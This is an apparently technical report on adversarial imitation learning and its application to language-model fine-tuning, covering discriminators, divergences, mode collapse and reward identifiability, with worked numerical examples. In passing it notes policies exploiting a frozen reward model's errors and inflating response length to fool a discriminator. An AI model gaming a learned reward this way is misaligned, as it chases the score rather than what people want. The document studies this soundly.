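# What the failures of adversarial imitation learning predict for training language models to be indistinguishable from their demonstrators

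## How adversarial imitation works, and how it is applied to language models

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recorded examples of a demonstrator performing it. The demonstrator may be a person or another program. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe the goal as approximating the demonstrator's policy, the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Engineers use imitation when good behaviour is easy to show but hard to specify. For example, many people can drive well or answer a question helpfully, but nobody has a satisfactory formula for either.

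Adversarial imitation alternates between training a policy and training a discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether a piece of behaviour came from the demonstrator or from the policy. The policy earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots in 2016. In late 2025, *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used it to make small language models answer like a much stronger one, and other groups followed in 2026. Discriminator-style alignment is fine-tuning of this kind, which trains a language model until a classifier can no longer tell its responses from the demonstrators'.

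### Supervised copying and its weakness

The simplest way to imitate is to treat every recorded decision as a labelled example, with the situation as input and the demonstrator's action as the right answer. Roboticists call this behaviour cloning. The version for language models is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model receives a prompt and the opening of a demonstrated response, and training raises the probability it gives to the next token (a word or part of a word) that the demonstrator wrote. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response and $\pi$ for the policy, SFT solves

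$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{demonstrations}}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right].$$

The policy was trained only on situations that the demonstrator reached, so when it acts alone, one error can take it somewhere unfamiliar. Suppose it errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while the situation is familiar, and at every remaining step after its first error. An error at step $t$ of a task with $T$ steps then leads to about $T - t$ more, and the expected total grows as $T^2\varepsilon$. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives this as the worst case for supervised copying and notes that some problems attain it. For an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, the worst-case bound is 10 errors, compared with an average of 0.1 if errors were independent.

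Their remedy, an algorithm named DAgger, runs the policy, has the demonstrator say what they would have done in the situations it reached, and adds those answers to the training data. This requires a demonstrator who is available during training, so it can't be done with only a fixed dataset of human answers.

For a language model, the situation is all the text so far. If the model writes one odd sentence, it must then continue text that no demonstrator ever had to continue. This mismatch is called exposure bias, and *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) gives it as a reason to go beyond SFT when one model copies another.

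That account makes the worry about SFT seem more settled than it is. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) re-analysed supervised copying with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses. They proved that copying need not get worse as tasks lengthen if the total reward for a task stays within a fixed range and the class of candidate policies is not too complex and contains the demonstrator's own policy. The guarantee weakens when the demonstrator's choices vary at random, as when a writer would phrase the same answer differently tomorrow. If the possible total reward also grows with length, quadratic growth can return. In their small test on language generation, length made little difference to the imitator's performance, although the pattern was less clear than in their control tasks. Compounding error is therefore a fair reason to try alternatives to SFT, but it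 does not prove that SFT must fail on long responses.

### The algorithm of Ho and Ermon

Before 2016 the main alternative to supervised copying was inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour and then trains a policy to maximise it. Many such methods had to solve a full reinforcement learning problem each time they revised the inferred reward. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) proved that this process produces a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the demonstrator's. An occupancy measure records how often each pair of situation and action occurs when a policy runs. An algorithm can therefore try to match these frequencies directly, using a discriminator to detect the mismatch. Their algorithm, GAIL, does this by repeating a short loop.

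1. Run the current policy and record the situations it meets and the actions it takes.
2. Adjust the discriminator by one gradient step, so that it separates these records from the demonstrator's a little better.
3. Score each recorded pair of situation and action with the discriminator, and treat the score as the reward.
4. Update the policy towards actions that lead to a higher total reward over the rest of the run.
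5. Go back to the first step, because the policy now behaves differently and the old discriminator is out of date.

The loop addresses the weakness of supervised copying in two ways. First, the policy receives feedback on situations it reached itself, including those its own mistakes produced. Second, because step 4 counts later rewards, an action that looks harmless but leads to situations the demonstrator never visits will lower the total. The loop needs no further help from the demonstrator, but it does need many runs in the environment. Ho and Ermon report using about as many as it took to train their demonstrators with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

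Ho and Ermon started the policy and the discriminator from random weights, and suggested that starting the policy from behaviour cloning would speed up learning. They limited the size of each policy update so that noisy estimates would not change the policy too much. Their formula includes an optional bonus for random behaviour, which they used in only one task. Their discriminator outputs the probability that a pair came from the learner, so the policy tries to lower it. Most papers on language models use the opposite labels, and this report does the same from here on, so a high score means "looks like the demonstrator".

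### What the discriminator estimates

Write $D(y \mid x)$ for the discriminator's probability that response $y$ to prompt $x$ came from the human demonstrators. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{human}}}\left[\log D(y\mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{model}}}\left[\log\left(1 - D(y\mid x)\right)\right],$$

where $p_{\text{human}}$ and $p_{\text{model}}$ are the probabilities with which the demonstrators and the policy give each response. The first term rewards high scores on demonstrations, the second low scores on the policy's outputs.

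The best possible discriminator has a simple form. A single response $y$ contributes $p_{\text{human}}\log D + p_{\text{model}}\log(1-D)$ to the total. Setting the derivative to zero gives $p_{\text{human}}/D = p_{\text{model}}/(1-D)$, and so

$$D^*(y\mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{human}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{human}}(y\mid x)+p_{\text{model}}(y\mid x)}.$$

This result comes from *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), the work on image generation from which GAIL took its two-player scheme. It can be rearranged as $D^*/(1-D^*) = p_{\text{human}}/p_{\text{model}}$. The right-hand side is the density ratio, which measures how much likelier the demonstrator is than the policy to produce the response. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole family of methods as a cycle of sampling from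 the policy, estimating the density ratio, and turning that ratio into a reward.

For example, someone asks how to fix a dripping tap, and there are three kinds of response: a short list of steps (A), a question about the type of tap (B), and a long, thorough guide (C).

| Response | Human frequency | Model frequency | Density ratio | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short steps | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.75 |
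| B: question back | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C: long guide | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.17 |

The policy's average score is 0.38. A policy-gradient update makes above-average responses more frequent and below-average ones less frequent, so A's frequency rises and C's falls, as they should. B's frequency also rises at first because its score of 0.50 is above average, although its frequency was already right. If that frequency rises above 0.3, B's next score falls below 0.50, and later updates raise its frequency less and eventually lower it.

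That correction depends on retraining the discriminator. If the discriminator were frozen, the policy would earn the most reward by always giving response A. Suppose the policy has moved most of the way there and gives A, B and C with frequencies of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. A discriminator retrained on those outputs would score the three responses 0.40, 0.79 and 0.83, so the policy would now earn more reward for B and C than for A. Training can settle only when the policy's frequencies equal the human ones. The ideal score is then 0.5 for every response, and no response earns more than another.

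Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this process converges on an exact match under the generous assumptions that both models can represent whatever function they need, the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round, and the policy's probabilities can change freely. In practice, the discriminator gets only a few gradient steps on a finite sample.

Methods also differ in how they turn the score into a reward. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses $\log D$, and *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses $D$. *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) derives the log-odds, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which for an ideal discriminator is the logarithm of the density ratio. All three rewards rank the responses to a prompt identically, but they differ in how heavily they penalize responses that humans almost never give,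 and so in which measure of distance between the human and policy distributions training reduces.

### From control tasks to language models

Sun and van der Schaar treat each token as a separate action. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new situation is the old text with that token added. Under this description, SFT is exactly behaviour cloning. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser description that suits most of the recent methods. It treats the prompt as the situation and the whole response as a single action, after which the episode ends.

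In either picture, the environment is predictable, because choosing a token only adds it to the text. A robot, whose leg may slip, has to learn by trial what its actions do. GAIL was hard to use because it needed many runs in an environment, but for a language model those runs consist of generating text, so the policy can produce new samples for the discriminator whenever computing power is available. This holds for single answers, but not for agents that browse the web or run code, because they again act in an outside world they can't fully predict.

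GAIL's networks began with random weights, whereas a pretrained language model can already write fluent text of almost any kind. Many recipes also run SFT on the demonstrations before adversarial training. Chi and colleagues found this warm-up important for both the policy and the discriminator. They suggest that without it, the discriminator too easily tells the policy's text from the demonstrations early on, so training starts with the two out of balance.

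Generating text also changes how the policy learns from the discriminator. In an image generator, the gradient can flow from the discriminator back through the image. A language model samples discrete tokens, and no gradient passes through that sampling step, so researchers treat the discriminator's score as a reward and use reinforcement learning. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes an advantage for each one, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. It then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, while limiting how much each update can change the policy.

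GRPO takes its baseline from the group, so it does not need to train another network to predict rewards, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists among its benefits. But the normalisation has side effects. If most responses in a group receive the same score, their advantages shrink towards zero and the policy learns little from the group, however bad the responses were, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out. Small gaps also count as much as large ones, so two responses with scores of 0.51 and 0.49 get the same advantages as two with 0.9 and 0.1. When the policy nearly matches its demonstrator, the remaining gaps may be mostly estimation error, and the policy could still be making full-sized updates. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* identifies this conversion of scores into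 advantages as the central difficulty of the adversarial approach.

The last addition is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the second term is zero when the policy and reference agree, and grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets its weight. For a fixed reward, the best policy is the reference with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled. Li, Zhang and colleagues use this closed form in their analysis.

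In the dripping tap example, with the log-odds as the reward, the original model as the reference and a weight of $\beta = 1$, the multipliers are the density ratios 3, 1 and 0.2, and the policy reaches the human frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in a single step. With $\beta = 0.5$ it overshoots to about 0.85, 0.14 and 0.01. Retraining the discriminator would correct the overshoot, but the penalty would still pull the policy toward the reference. With $\beta = 0.1$ and an ideal discriminator at every round, the balance point is about 0.57, 0.31 and 0.12. The penalty that protects the model's existing abilities therefore also keeps it somewhat short of a perfect match. Damani and colleagues also found the penalty generally less effective than the adversarial reward at keeping outputs varied and similar in structure to human ones.

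The formulas don't specify what the discriminator gets as input, so designers have to choose it. Damani and colleagues warn that a discriminator given raw text can rely on any statistical difference between the sources, such as wordiness or formatting. They instead give it selected features of the response. Wiliński and colleagues restrict theirs to eight named properties. Even so, length became a shortcut when they froze the discriminator, and the policy's responses grew far longer than the demonstrations. An online discriminator, retrained on recent outputs, suppressed the effect.

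### The contrast with reward models trained on preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, uses a different kind of learned reward. Annotators see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to give the preferred response the higher score, and the language model is trained to produce responses that score highly.

Chi and colleagues train their discriminator with the standard loss for preference reward models, always treating the demonstrator's response as the preferred one. Its ideal score is again the logarithm of the density ratio, plus a constant for each prompt that GRPO subtracts away. But a preference label records that somebody judged one response better, while a discriminator's label records where a response came from. Quality therefore affects the discriminator's score only so far as it helps to tell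 the sources apart.

In the tap example, suppose that people comparing the three responses like the long guide, C, best, though few of them would write one. A preference model gives C the highest score. The discriminator gives it 0.17, the lowest of the three, because humans rarely produce it and the model often does.

Sun and van der Schaar point out that the two responses in a preference comparison usually come from the same language model, so signs of who wrote them cannot explain which one won. A discriminator, however, compares text from two different writers, and a habitual verb or a way of laying out lists may distinguish them better than anything a user would care about. On the other hand, demonstrations are often already available, while comparisons cost money and annotators disagree.

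Developers also usually train a preference model once and freeze it. Chi and colleagues criticize RLHF for this, because a policy can learn to exploit a fixed model's errors, and they present the continually updated discriminator as a remedy. Updating helps when exploiting an error makes the policy's outputs differ from the demonstrations, but the discriminator will keep rewarding mistakes that the demonstrators themselves make.

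### Three weaknesses and the evidence on them

Adversarial imitation can lose variety. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that a generator trained too long against an outdated discriminator may collapse onto a few outputs, a failure now called mode collapse. The learned reward is ambiguous, since many different rewards explain the same demonstrations, and the discriminator's may not be the one the demonstrators had in mind. Adversarial imitation also has a demonstrator ceiling, because a perfect copy performs only as well as the original. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis treat matching the demonstrator's performance as part of the purpose of imitation learning.

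No single kind of evidence can settle whether these weaknesses carry over to language models. A theorem applies to language models as well as robots if its assumptions hold, but the cleanest theorems assume an ideal discriminator and unlimited data. Thought experiments about an imitator with abilities unlike the human's can reveal a failure that no current system is capable of, but they leave open how often it would occur. In simulated control, researchers know the true reward, so they can measure exactly how far an imitator falls short of its demonstrator. However, the policies in these experiments typically start from scratch and have no reference model to limit how far they drift. Text generators from before large language models share the problem of discrete tokens but lack the broad pretraining that may protect variety.

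Fine-tuning experiments test the method itself, but their demonstrators and scoring limit what can be concluded from them. Wiliński and colleagues, for example, took their demonstrations from a prompted frontier model and used a single language model to judge the results, and they acknowledge that some of the measured gain may reflect that judge's preferences for style and length. Tests in which people try to tell models from humans come closest to the goal of being indistinguishable. But a model that fools a person in a few minutes of conversation may not fool a classifier trained on thousands of examples, or vice versa.

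## What theory says about loss of variety

Under the assumptions of Goodfellow and colleagues' proof, the policy matches the human distribution exactly, so it gives every kind of response as often as people do and mode collapse cannot occur. Variety can be lost only where those assumptions fail. A policy that cannot represent the human distribution can only approximate it, and the divergence it minimises determines which approximation it learns. A policy that changes too much between discriminator updates can swing from one kind of response to another. A discriminator of limited capacity may not detect that some kinds of response are missing.

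### The divergence being minimised

A divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero only when they are identical. The KL divergence, which appeared above as a penalty, changes when its two arguments swap places. The forward version averages over human responses and the reverse version over the policy's:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{human}}\,\|\,p_{\text{model}})=\sum_y p_{\text{human}}(y)\log\frac{p_{\text{human}}(y)}{p_{\text{model}}(y)},$$

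$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{model}}\,\|\,p_{\text{human}})=\sum_y p_{\text{model}}(y)\log\frac{p_{\text{model}}(y)}{p_{\text{human}}(y)}.$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, $m=(p_{\text{human}}+p_{\text{model}})/2$:

$$D_{\text{JS}}=\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{human}}\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{model}}\,\|\,m).$$

The forward KL becomes very large if the policy almost never gives a response that people often give. If the policy can't match people exactly, it minimizes the forward KL by spreading its probability over everything they do, even if it then also produces things they rarely do. This is called mode-covering, where a mode is a peak of the distribution, here a common kind of response. The reverse KL becomes very large if the policy often gives a response that people almost never give, but it penalizes leaving out human responses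 only slightly. For example, if people give two responses equally often, a policy that always gives one of them has a reverse KL of only $\log 2$, about 0.69. This encourages mode-seeking, in which the policy concentrates on some human modes and neglects others.

For example, suppose that people asked to write a note declining an invitation write a formal note 49% of the time, a casual note 49%, and an awkward mixture of the two 2%. Suppose also that a limited policy can only be one-sided, writing a formal note 98% of the time and each of the other kinds 1%, or flat, writing each kind one third of the time.

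| Divergence | Reward that reduces it | One-sided policy | Flat policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | $p_{\text{human}}/p_{\text{model}}$ | 1.58 | 0.32 |
| Reverse KL | $\log(p_{\text{human}}/p_{\text{model}})$ | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.19 | 0.10 |

Forward KL and Jensen–Shannon favour the flat policy, while reverse KL favours the one-sided policy by a small margin. If people wrote the awkward mixture 3% of the time instead of 2%, with the rest split evenly, reverse KL would also favour the flat policy, at 0.55 against 0.64 for the one-sided policy. The tendency of reverse KL to seek one mode therefore depends on how strongly people avoid what lies between the modes.

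The link between the log-ratio reward and reverse KL follows from the definition. The policy's average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{model}}}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{human}}(y)}{p_{\text{model}}(y)}\right]=-D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{model}}\,\|\,p_{\text{human}}),$$

so raising one lowers the other. A policy update treats the discriminator's score as fixed, although the score depends on $p_{\text{model}}$. This does no harm here. The term it ignores is the change in the policy's total probability, which is always zero.

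As Sun and van der Schaar show, SFT reduces the forward KL without a discriminator, because the policy affects that divergence only through the log-probability it gives to demonstrations. Chi and colleagues' method corresponds to reverse KL, since its ideal score amounts to the log ratio. Chirra and colleagues pair GAIL's reward with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and they list $\log D$, the reward that Wiliński and colleagues use, under a divergence they don't name. With an ideal discriminator and small updates, that divergence is twice the KL from $m$ to $p_{\text{human}}$. Without the factor of two, it is 0.13 for the one-sided policy and 0.24 for the flat one, so it favours the one-sided policy more clearly than reverse KL does. Damani and colleagues use $D$ itself as the reward, which reduces the KL from $p_{\text{human}}$ to $m$. That KL is nearly the same for both policies, at 0.14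 for the one-sided policy and 0.13 for the flat one.

If the policy can match people exactly, all of these divergences reach zero at the same point and the choice between them matters much less. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) proved in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* that the gradients of forward and reverse KL agree to a first approximation close to a match. They also trained a one-layer network to copy a teacher's next-token probabilities for a varying number of contexts. With few contexts, the network could match the teacher, and both divergences gave nearly the same entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. With more contexts than the network could handle, forward KL left its probabilities more spread out than the teacher's. Reverse KL usually left them less spread out, but it left them more spread out when the number of contexts grew too large or the teacher's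 probabilities were very diffuse.

Large language models show the same effect when a small one is trained to copy a larger one. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on its own outputs, using reverse KL to an 8-billion-parameter teacher. On competition mathematics problems, 18.5% of the teacher's tokens had high entropy, compared with 6.8% of the student's. Zucchet and Linderman traced the lower entropy of such students to the reverse KL rather than to training on their own outputs. Training used the teacher's token probabilities and no discriminator, so these experiments separate the effect of the divergence from other possible causes. However, they measure spread only at individual tokens, and a model's wording could become less varied while it still gives every kind of answer.

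This matters more for discriminator-style alignment the further the policy remains from its demonstrators. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) argues that the conditions under which forward and reverse KL agree rarely hold when a small model copies a much larger one. A large pretrained model copying ordinary human answers may be able to get closer to its demonstrators, in which case the theory would predict a smaller loss of variety.

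### The alternating game

In *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, a survey of generative adversarial networks (GANs), Goodfellow (2016) argued that the choice of divergence can't be the main reason image generators collapse. Generators trained to reduce an approximation of the forward KL still produced only a few modes. Reverse KL favours covering as many modes as the model can, but generators often produced fewer. He concluded that the training procedure causes the collapse.

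His explanation concerns which player responds to the other. The discriminator maximises an objective $V$, and the policy minimises it. The exact-match proof solves $\min_{\text{policy}}\max_D V$, in which the discriminator gives its best response to each policy. In the reverse order, $\max_D\min_{\text{policy}}V$, the policy responds to a fixed discriminator. As in the dripping tap example, the policy then does best to give only the highest-scoring response, because no weighted average of fixed scores can exceed the highest. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (Barnett, 2018) proved this for continuous discriminators on closed and bounded data. Alternating gradient steps don't clearly favour either order, but Goodfellow suggested that they often behave like the second.

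When that happens, the discriminator learns to reject the favoured response, the policy moves to another, and the discriminator learns to reject that one too. Goodfellow reproduces an experiment in which the data formed several clusters in a plane and the generator cycled among them, producing one at a time. He notes that complete collapse is rare in practice but partial collapse is common.

A small calculation shows when a policy will cycle. Suppose there are only formal and casual notes, people write each kind half the time, and the reward is the log ratio from an ideal discriminator. Li and colleagues analyse an update that penalises KL divergence from the previous round's policy, with weight $\beta$. If the policy fully optimises that objective, its odds of writing a formal note become the previous odds raised to the power $1-1/\beta$. Starting from 90%, the share of formal notes changes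 as follows.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.001 |

The policy cycles because it moves too far on scores that describe the previous policy, even though the discriminator is perfect in every round. Li and colleagues bound the error of the policies averaged over all rounds, but this doesn't guarantee that any single policy is accurate, and developers usually deploy a single policy. With $\beta=0.5$, for example, the average of each pair of successive policies is perfectly balanced, while every single policy is badly lopsided.

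Training recipes for language models tend to resemble the upper rows, because they limit each policy update and retrain the discriminator often. But GRPO's updates needn't shrink as the policy nears a match, so some oscillation could persist. Jin and colleagues found a related instability without a discriminator. In a toy task with 80 possible outputs and reverse-KL rewards, the student's most likely output changed about 7 times during training when the teacher concentrated its probability on few outputs, and about 84 times when the teacher spread it widely.

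In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) addressed the cycling problem. They point out that a policy might shift from made-up answers to unhelpful refusals. A discriminator trained only on fresh outputs would then get little training on made-up answers, and the policy could return to them. They therefore take half of each discriminator batch from a pool of earlier outputs. When they trained small models to copy GPT-5 Chat, this reduced the episodes in which the discriminator did worse than chance from six to one, and raised ratings by judge models by 1 to 2 percentage points. This is good evidence that discriminators for language models become less accurate as the policy changes, but weaker evidence about variety, because neither discriminator accuracy nor judged quality measures how many kinds of response a policy gives.

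### Discriminators of limited capacity

Even a stable game can end with kinds of response missing. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, considered all discriminators with $k$ adjustable parameters and asked how many different outputs a generator needs to fool every one of them. By fooling they mean that no discriminator's average score differs between real and generated data by more than $\varepsilon$. They proved that the generator can simply memorise $n$ random real examples and repeat them with equal frequency, provided that

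$$n \ge \frac{c\,k\,\log(Lk/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $L$ limits how quickly the score can change as the parameters change. The result then holds with probability at least $1-e^{-k}$.

The proof relies on the fact that, for any one discriminator, a random sample of real examples gives nearly the same average score as the full distribution, and the chance of a large error shrinks exponentially with the sample size. Discriminators with similar parameters give similar scores, so it's enough to check a finite grid of them. The grid grows exponentially with $k$, so a sample roughly proportional to $k$ is large enough to be accurate for all discriminators at once. More real data doesn't help the discriminator, because the limit comes from its capacity.

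For language models, the number of distinct responses this theorem requires depends heavily on the size of the discriminator. Chi and colleagues build theirs from the student model, so a student with 7 billion parameters faces a discriminator of about the same size. Ignoring the constant and the logarithm, and with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the theorem then requires the generator to have about 700 billion distinct responses, whereas Chi and colleagues had around 200,000 demonstrations. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect a large discriminator to miss a drastic collapse. It doesn't guarantee detection either, because a generator with far fewer responses might still fool the discriminators that training finds. A discriminator that weighed only eight properties of a response, like those that Wiliński and colleagues chose so that people could inspect the reward, would have about nine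 parameters, and the same rough formula gives 900 responses. If such a discriminator couldn't tell the policy from people, that would be weak evidence of a match. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that, for restricted discriminators in general, a small measured distance may mean that the distributions are close or that the test is too weak to separate them.

For language models, how the discriminator sees the responses may matter more than its size. Imagine a policy with one fixed answer to each prompt, drawn at random from the answers people would give. Someone who asked it each question once would see the same mixture of formal, casual and awkward answers as from people. Only repeating a question would reveal that the answer never changes. A discriminator that scores one response at a time, on prompts it has rarely seen, is in nearly the same position. Chi and colleagues collected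 one teacher response per prompt and made three passes over the data, the first as a warm-up, so their discriminator had little chance to learn how answers to a single prompt should vary. GRPO also cannot reverse a complete collapse of this kind, because identical responses all get zero advantage.

Goodfellow describes a remedy from image generation called minibatch features, which lets the discriminator compare each sample with others and detect when they are too similar. The equivalent for language models would be to show the discriminator several answers to the same prompt together. InfoGAIL, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe, instead gives the policy an extra input that selects among modes of behaviour.

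### Broad support and the KL penalty

The image generators in Goodfellow's survey had to learn every mode from scratch. A pretrained language model gives some probability to every possible response, and SFT, which tends to cover every mode in its data, raises the probability of the kinds of response that demonstrators give. The main danger is therefore that adversarial training removes variety the model already has.

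However, the policy learns only from responses it samples, so a kind of response that still has some probability can be slow to recover even when the reward favours it, and the rarest kinds are most at risk. If the policy writes casual notes one time in a thousand, a group of eight samples has less than a 1% chance of containing one. The discriminator might give casual notes a very high score, but the policy would seldom receive it.

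A KL penalty towards the starting model helps to prevent such neglect, but how well is disputed. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every response some probability, the best policy under the penalty does too, and concludes that collapse is impossible. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this guarantee can be useless in practice. When the penalty is weak, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ turns small differences in reward into enormous differences in probability. At their illustrative setting of $\beta=0.001$, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the ratio of one response's probability to another's by about 22,000. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the collapse to maximising average reward,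 which the penalty counteracts but does not remove.

Experiments partly support both positions. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that variety kept falling without a penalty, and that adding one preserved some of the starting model's variety but lowered training accuracy. Researchers agree less on whether the penalty's direction matters. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), models trained with a reverse-KL penalty to solve problems settled on one style of solution, while those trained with a forward-KL penalty used several. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that either direction can produce collapse, and that the strength of the penalty and the scale of the rewards matter more.

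These studies of reinforcement learning mostly concern rewards that stay fixed, such as a correct final answer, whereas an online discriminator raises the reward for responses the policy produces too rarely compared with people. Suppose that the starting model writes formal notes 60% of the time and casual ones 40%, people write each half the time, the reward is the log ratio, and the penalty weight is $\beta=0.1$. If the discriminator is ideal for the starting model but then frozen, the best policy nearly collapses to casual notes, writing formal ones only 2.5% of the time. If the discriminator stays ideal throughout training, the balance point is 51% formal notes, almost the same as the human rate. In general, the balance point with an online discriminator is proportional to $p_{\text{human}}^{1/(1+\beta)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta/(1+\beta)}$, a weighted geometric average of the human and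 reference probabilities, which keeps any kind of response that is common in both.

This protection applies only to differences the discriminator can detect. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that when two responses earn equal rewards, penalised training leaves their relative probabilities unchanged from the reference model. If a discriminator cannot tell formal notes from casual ones, the policy will keep producing them in the same proportions as after SFT, even if people write them in quite different proportions.

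### The prediction for language models

The main kinds of human response should survive discriminator-style alignment if the online discriminator is capable, policy updates are small, and the starting model already gives those kinds of response. Theory therefore does not predict that this training will generally reduce a language model to a few stock responses. It does predict that variety will shrink among answers to the same prompt, especially for rare kinds of answer and for differences the discriminator can't detect. A frozen discriminator with a weak penalty should preserve much less variety. Damani and colleagues found that an adversarial reward kept outputs more varied than a KL penalty did, which fits the prediction that the main kinds of response will survive.

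A proper test would collect many human and model answers to each of a set of new prompts and sort the answers into kinds. It would have to compare the adversarially trained model with people as well as with the SFT model. Zucchet and Linderman proved that a model at an optimum of the forward KL has higher average entropy than its teacher, by exactly the remaining divergence. An SFT model may therefore be more varied than its demonstrators, and adversarial training may remove some variety that people never had.

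The optimistic half of the prediction would be wrong if training with a strong online discriminator and small updates still eliminated common human answers that the SFT model gave. The pessimistic half would be wrong if the policy matched the human spread of answers to each new prompt, even though its discriminator had only judged single responses and the SFT model's spread was clearly different from the human one. Checkpoints from different stages of training would help identify why answers disappeared. Cycling would make different kinds of answer dominate at different times, while a mode-seeking divergence or a weak discriminator would leave the same kinds missing throughout.

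## What theory says about the reward a discriminator learns

Adversarial training produces a discriminator as well as a policy, and developers may want to keep the discriminator's score as a reward. Wiliński and colleagues designed their discriminator to be reused in this way. They use the same kind of score to train a policy and to pick the best of 16 candidate answers. If such a score measured what the demonstrators value, developers could train later models on it or use it as a measure of human preferences. Whether it can serve these purposes depends on how much of a demonstrator's reward can be inferred from their behaviour, which researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have studied since the late 1990s.

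### Many rewards for one behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards under which an observed policy is optimal. The set is large, a problem they called degeneracy. It includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. They suggested choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from worse ones. This heuristic rules out the zero reward but doesn't guarantee that the chosen reward is the one the demonstrator had in mind.

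Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, had already described one source of the ambiguity. Let $s$ be the current situation, $a$ the action and $s'$ the next situation. Potential-based shaping replaces a reward $r$ with

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The potential $\Phi$ can assign any number to each situation, except that it must be zero once the episode has ended. Each step adds a potential that the next step subtracts, so the total over a whole episode changes only by $-\Phi(s_0)$. This depends only on the starting situation, which the policy doesn't affect, so the optimal policy stays the same.

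For example, take a reward that scores a response token by token, with no discounting, and set $\Phi$ to 5 for every unfinished response that begins with "Certainly" and to 0 otherwise. Shaping adds 5 points when that word is written and subtracts them when the response ends. Somebody who looked only at the first token's reward would conclude that the demonstrators love the word, yet the shaped reward ranks complete responses exactly as the original does. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from rescaling, shaping is the only change to a reward that preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

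A demonstrator whose choices vary reveals more than one who always takes the best action. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed a demonstrator who maximises reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of its choices, so that better actions are likelier but every action has some probability. They proved that the rewards consistent with such a policy $\pi$ are exactly

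$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[v(s')\right],$$

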